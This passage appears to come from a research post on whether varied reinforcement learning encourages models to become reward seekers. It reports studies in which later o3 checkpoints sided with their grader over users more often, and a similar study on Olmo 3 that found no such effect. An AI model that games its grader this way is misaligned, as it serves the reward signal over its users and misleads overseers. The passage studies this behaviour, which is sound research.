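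The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. If a model trains for 1,000 steps in one environment, a trick that works only there benefits from all 1,000, as does a general strategy. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick benefits from only ten, while the general strategy still benefits from all 1,000. One such general strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Developers vary training to make their models more capable, so it would be useful to know whether this also encourages that strategy.

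Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to side with its grader. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained each on documents that described what its grader wanted and what someone else, such as its users, wanted instead. The later versions sided with the grader more often. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on one model does not refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ in many ways. To explain the difference, researchers would have to measure how strongly each training run rewarded attention to the grader, which is the kind of measurement van der Weij and colleagues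 propose.
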